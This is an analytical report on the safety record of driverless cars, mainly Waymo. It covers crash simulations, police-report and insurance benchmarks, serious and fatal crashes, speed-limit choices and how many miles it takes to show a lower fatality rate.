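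An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed how each vehicle had moved. The researchers then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software replacing one human driver at a time. They distinguished the *initiator*, whose unexpected action led to the crash, from the *responder*, who had to react to it. For example, when one car turns left across another's path, the turning car is usually the initiator. They simulated some crashes twice, once with the software in each role, for a total of 91 simulations.

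| Waymo's role | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because Waymo designed its software not to run red lights, drift out of its lane or turn without a sufficient gap, as the human drivers had done. The simulations confirm that the software followed its rules in these 52 situations, with simulated sensors and no hardware faults. They cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated vehicle would make, because every case comes from a human driver's crash.

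The responder results are more informative because another driver had already created the danger. The researchers made the test harder by assuming that the other party would do nothing to avoid the collision and by keeping the worst result from five runs of each simulation. Of the 32 crashes that Waymo's software avoided, it avoided 20 without hard braking or sharp steering. In one example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the Waymo car has a green light but predicts that a speeding car will run the red light, and slows down until that car has passed.

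Some of this success must come from obeying the speed limit. When the human responder had been speeding, Waymo's software approached at the limit instead, and the researchers adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They did not report how much of the benefit came from the lower speed and how much from better reactions.

The next table shows the four collisions that became less severe. In each one, another vehicle turned left across Waymo's path. The risk listed for each collision is the highest faced by anyone involved.

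| Impact speed of human driver | Impact speed of Waymo's software | Serious injury risk, human driver | Serious injury risk, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 km/h | 56 km/h | 48% | 37% |
| 82 km/h | 47 km/h | 29% | 12% |
| 63 km/h | 21 km/h | 11% | 0.7% |
| 68 km/h | 39 km/h | 29% | 13% |

Three of the four crashes that became less severe would still exceed a 10% limit on injury risk. The worst involved a motorcyclist, and Waymo's vehicle would have had to approach the junction more slowly or predict the turn earlier to bring the risk within the limit.

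### The always-attentive reference driver

The human drivers in fatal crashes are an easy standard to beat, because many were drunk, distracted or slow to react. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore used the model driver from Waymo's release criteria as their benchmark. This model driver is always sober and attentive, which no real driver is. Its response time varies with how quickly the danger becomes apparent, unlike the fixed delays in the UN's lane-keeping guidance.

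The comparison covers the 16 situations in which Waymo's software, as responder, needed an emergency manoeuvre. It excludes cases where the car was hit from behind and crashes that the software avoided by driving normally. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions (75%), and the reference driver prevented 10 (62.5%) and made five of its other six less severe.

A difference of two collisions is too small to show how much better the software is in general, but the software had a lower injury risk than the reference driver in every case. The reference driver's strong result also suggests that an attentive person could have prevented most of these deaths without automation.

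The comparison does not test whether Waymo chose a safe speed because, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, the reference driver copies the software's behaviour before the conflict, including its travel speed. If the software drove past a row of vans at 60 km/h, so would the reference driver, and the software could still perform better by braking sooner. Regulators who rely on such a test would need a separate one in which the careful driver also chooses the speed.

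### Keeping to the limit when traffic does not

Waymo's 2021 software was designed never to exceed the speed limit, and Mobileye's *RSS explained* says that automated vehicles in general will never exceed it. This may annoy drivers behind them, and some people argue that matching the speed of surrounding traffic would be safer.

On a city street, the risk of injury is a reason for an automated vehicle not to match the speed of traffic that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 50 km/h and the vehicle travels with traffic at 60, it hits a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead at a speed of 49 km/h, compared with 32 km/h if it had kept to the limit. This raises the risk of serious injury from 13% to about a third. Driving at 60 instead of 50 saves the passengers two minutes over 10 km without stops.

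Driving at 50 km/h makes it more likely that someone will run into the back of the vehicle. But if the driver behind doesn't notice it and hits it at 60, the closing speed is only 10 km/h, and two cars of equal weight each have a delta-v of about 5 km/h. The argument for matching traffic is stronger on a motorway, where there are normally no pedestrians and slower vehicles force others to change lanes. Even there, the studies of slow drivers give little reason to think that keeping to the limit is dangerous when others exceed it by 10 km/h.

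Tesla instead lets drivers choose a speed profile in its driver-assistance software. A person still supervises that software, so the car is not an automated vehicle in the sense used here, but driverless vehicles could offer the same choice. A passenger who picked a faster setting would save time, while people outside the vehicle would bear most of the added risk. An injury limit would have to apply to the fastest setting available, since the average over all settings could meet the limit even if the fastest did not.

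British and Texan rules both call for driverless vehicles to be able to obey traffic law, which leaves little room for deliberate speeding. Neither set of rules ensures that a lawful speed is low enough for how far the vehicle can see ahead.

Slowing down for a blocked view carries a greater risk of being hit from behind than keeping to the limit does. In all three collisions that were unchanged in the Chandler simulations, another vehicle struck Waymo's from behind. Waymo's vehicle was waiting at a red light in one, starting to move off in another and travelling at a constant speed in the third, so slow driving did not cause them. But braking from 50 to 10 km/h beside a parked van could lead to more such crashes. If an inattentive driver hits the slowed car at 50 km/h and the two cars weigh the same, each has a delta-v of 20 km/h. That could cause lasting neck symptoms but is unlikely to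 cause a MAIS3+ injury.

A target based only on MAIS3+ injuries would therefore encourage slowing sharply for a pedestrian who might be there, whereas a target based on crash counts would discourage it. Slowing earlier and more gently reduces the risk of being hit from behind but takes a few seconds longer.

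## What crash records of automated vehicles show about serious injury

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is far enough to compare their real crashes, rather than simulated ones, with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes this comparison on its safety data page and includes every crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

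| Worst outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |

Waymo publishes the rates and reductions, from which the counts can be calculated. The intervals include only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human benchmark. In a September post, Waymo concluded that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each of the 841 crashes that did not happen would have injured one person.

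"Serious" here means the police recorded someone as killed or as having an "A" injury. This is only a rough guide to MAIS3+ injuries, but the comparison is still fair because Waymo uses the same scale for both groups.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo compares its fleet with a crash rate based on police records and official traffic volumes for the counties where it operates. The rate covers only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The crashed-vehicle rate is the right comparison because an automated fleet usually has only one of its own cars in a crash. Using the rate of crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

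The next step adjusts for where the cars drive. If a city has six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and people do 20% of their driving in the centre, the average is 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving there should be 4.8. Waymo weights small areas of each city in this way. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the traffic volumes are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

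Waymo also raises its benchmark for all injury crashes by nearly half to account for those that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the 95% figure does not depend on it.

### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, accounted for under-reporting by removing the automated vehicles' minor crashes rather than adjusting the human figures. All three work for IIHS, which makes their study the main independent check on Waymo's figures.

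Companies filed 1,692 federal reports on 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers excluded incidents off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, such as running over small debris. For the remaining 736, they read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even with the "maybe" cases included.

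That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75 to −60%) |
| Struck another car from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% (−98 to −63%) |
| Was struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% (−65 to +3%) |
| Side or angled impact | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% (−74 to −41%) |
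| Single vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% (−94 to −60%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% (−89 to −68%) |

The 40% drop in being struck from behind could be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval includes zero. Still, the result counts against the idea that cautious automated cars lead to many more rear-end crashes. Waymo's rate for cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes.

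The overall result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. The rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, far higher than for human drivers, if they had counted all 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, and 0.5 if they had counted only the 25 they were confident about. A target based on crash counts therefore needs a definition of a crash.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

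The problem is larger in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for under-reporting. The choice of area therefore changes the benchmark more than threefold. Waymo's benchmark is the better match because its cars drove mostly in the city. San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Even if that part of the benchmark were too high by the same factor, human drivers would be expected to have about 35 serious crashes in all, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

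### The serious and fatal crashes so far

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a lawyer's review of the federal reports, lists three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a car travelling at about 98 mph (158 km/h) hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph (13 km/h) to turn right. Another car hit the rider less than a second later and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against an unoccupied Waymo moving at about 5 mph (8 km/h). Reyes notes that these are early accounts, some of them from Waymo itself, and that they do not establish who was at fault.

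Other people's speed is also prominent in recent crashes with serious injuries. The Machine Record describes four crashes in which a speeding vehicle hit a Waymo, and in all four the people reported as seriously or critically hurt were in the speeding vehicle. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, an SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, according to Waymo's report, reproduced in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Los Angeles in September, an SUV crossed a junction against the direction of traffic and hit a slowing Waymo head-on. In Atlanta in October, a car hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo. In Phoenix in November, a car hit one of two Waymos stopped at a junction.

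The Machine Record describes two more crashes, both in July, that began when a human driver hit someone outside a car. In Miami Beach, a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. In Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian and then crossed into the path of a Waymo, injuring two of the Waymo's riders less severely.

These reports suggest that Waymo's count of three serious crashes may be low. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries through the end of 2024. The two fatal crashes of 2025 and the Scottsdale crash bring the total to five by June 2026. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and until then lists the severity as unknown. The police may also have rated some of these injuries below "A". If all five belong in the count, the reduction is 91%, with an interval of 80 to 97%.

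Less severe crashes follow the same pattern. Two reviews in the newsletter Understanding AI, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* and *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, cover all 123 Waymo crashes between mid-February 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 74 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only a handful to which Waymo's software might have contributed, mostly by stopping in a bad place or braking suddenly. Three injuries happened when a passenger opened a door into a cyclist or scooter rider, and one when a wheel came off.

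One crash in the second review involved the choice of speed. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 to 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h). By the Waymo researchers' formula, this cut an average pedestrian's risk of serious injury from 9% to 3%. The car was under the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone began about 12 metres away. At 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the child, because it took 17² − 6² = 253 off the square of the car's speed in mph, and 15² is only 225.

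### Fewer collisions or gentler ones?

In the IIHS figures, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, mostly because it had fewer crashes overall, but also because fewer of its crashes involved an injury. It had 0.32 times as many crashes as human drivers. Someone had a known injury in 22% of its crashes, compared with 37% of human drivers' crashes, or 0.60 times as often. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.60 gives 0.19, which is an 81% reduction.

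Even the lower chance of injury may have little to do with driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. If crashes with unknown injury status are counted as injury crashes, people were hurt in six of the 31 crashes with empty cars and 15 of the 33 with occupied ones. If all the cars had been occupied and had the same injury rate as the occupied ones, about 29 of the 64 crashes, or 45%, would have caused injuries. The matching figure for human drivers is 42%. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that crashes involving occupied Waymos are less likely to injure someone than those involving human drivers.

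Having fewer people at risk is still a benefit. It would shrink if empty taxis added a lot of traffic, but a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars it replaced to have as many injury crashes.

Waymo's larger data set shows which crashes disappeared.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
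|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, while crashes at junctions make up 8%, compared with 39%. Because side impacts are more dangerous than rear-end ones, this difference would reduce serious injuries by a larger percentage than injuries overall, even if each type of collision were just as violent.

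Airbag deployments are one way to test whether the remaining impacts are gentler. In rear-end crashes, Waymo had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment and 88 with an injury, a ratio of 0.39. The ratio for human drivers is 0.34 with a correction for unreported injuries and 0.50 without it. At junctions, Waymo's ratio is 0.80, and the human ratio is 0.60 with the correction and 0.88 without it. Waymo's ratio lies between the two human figures in both crash types, so neither type shows a clear difference. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed 95% less often than the benchmark, compared with 82% for airbags in any vehicle, probably because front airbags mostly protect people in the striking car and Waymo's car is usually the one struck.

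Delta-v would be a better measure, but Waymo publishes only one figure for it. In 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph (1.6 km/h). No comparable figure exists for human drivers, because people rarely report such bumps. Waymo's sensors could supply the full distribution of delta-v, which would show how many of the remaining crashes come close to the 10% injury thresholds.

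Roads with lower speed limits may also account for part of the result. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by area partly addresses the problem by comparing its cars with a benchmark from the same neighbourhoods, but a neighbourhood can contain both quiet streets and fast main roads.

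The best explanation for the 95% figure is therefore that Waymo vehicles avoid most collisions, especially the junction and single-vehicle crashes that tend to be severe. Lower impact speeds may also have helped, as they did in the Chandler simulations, but the public records are not enough to confirm this.

### Freeways

None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the evidence does not cover the speeds at which errors are most dangerous.

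Individual crash reports are a poor substitute for a serious-injury rate. A federal record copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a driverless Waymo that collided with a car while changing lanes on an Arizona freeway. No airbags deployed, and the record lists the severity of any injury as unknown.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would omit this crash even if it covered freeways, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records of human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody hits, so the rule is consistent, but it excludes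 crashes that a vehicle helps cause without being hit, which are one of the main ways an overcautious vehicle can hurt people.

### How many miles are enough

If a kind of crash happens at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−r × n). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

**upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

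US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so an automated fleet would need to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The required distance grows as human drivers become safer. It is 250 million miles at NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and would be 272 million at a rate of 1.10.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, popularized the argument that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before launch and need other methods too. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the death rate was 20% lower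 would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

Waymo's mileage has since caught up with the smaller number. It grew from 220 million miles in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271 million in June, or about 17 million a month. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in 16 months.

But Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes over those miles by June 2026. With two crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and matching the 2024 rate would take 525 million miles. That test is too harsh because the national rate counts each death once, while a fatal crash can involve several vehicles. Teoh and colleagues provide a fairer benchmark, in which human drivers in the cities they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet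 as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but does not prove it, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* repeats an estimate that Waymos are at least 3.2 times less likely than humans to have a fatal crash. The estimate may be right, but two crashes are too few to establish 3.2 as a lower bound.

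A fleet's safety can be tested much sooner with serious injuries than with deaths. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats human drivers, and Waymo now drives that far in less than a month. Kalra and Paddock's harder test, showing a 20% improvement, takes 11 billion miles for deaths, a distance over which about 120 deaths would occur at the human rate. The same number of serious-injury crashes would occur in about 570 million miles. At its current pace, Waymo would complete the test in less than three years using serious injuries and in more than 50 using deaths.

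### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls human drivers a "way too low" safety bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how far they travel. A better answer is that the gap is large enough to remain even if bad driving accounted for half of the 58 serious crashes in the benchmark, since Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer than the other 29.

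Waymo's cars may also have fewer injury crashes because they are newer and protect people better than the average car. Insurance claims, which do not depend on police records, can be used to check this. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. But liability claims depend partly on who was responsible, which favours a fleet that is mostly hit by others, and the claim counts do not separate minor injuries from MAIS3+ injuries.

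Calculations for rare events also assume a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software, so a long record could hide a dangerous new release. Waymo pools all versions and argues that most of its miles are recent. Its updates support this. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at the end of 2025, after 170 million miles. The rise to 95% six months later is what one would expect if its count had stayed at three. In that case, Waymo had no serious crashes over the 101 million miles added in those six months, or one if the Scottsdale crash is included, while human drivers would have had about 21. A release that doubled the risk of a rare kind of crash could still go unnoticed for months, which is why Waymo also assesses software against its acceptance criteria before using it.

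The results may not apply to new places either. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the comparison drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas has much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their findings to Waymo's future locations, and especially to other companies.

### Other operators

No other US operator publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and no federal rule requires operators to do so. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal reporting system for this omission. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report the miles driven with and without a human driver, by month and place.

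Waymo's record cannot stand for the whole industry, because the record of Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, was different. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Among those that happened in driverless operation, the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22%, compared with 16% for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, we cannot calculate how often it had either kind of crash.

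Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla redacts nearly all the important details from its federal reports, including the description of what happened. A short distance without an injury crash is also weak evidence of safety. If a fleet drove a million miles in Austin without an injury crash, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, close to Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for the city.

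Zoox, which Amazon owns, had five injury crashes in roughly the same period, some with a test driver on board. In one, a Zoox had stopped in a crosswalk, and a scooter rider who swerved to avoid it hit its rear corner. May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several smaller cities, had two injury crashes. In one, a safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. The hand kept the system from steering, and the vehicle hit a fire hydrant.

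China has the only other fleet of comparable size. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles (190 million km) without a driver. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about automated vehicles crashing. Even so, one failure became widely known in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers would have about 25 serious-injury crashes over 118 million miles at Waymo's US benchmark rate, so Apollo Go's record could already reveal a large difference from human drivers if the company or the government released it.
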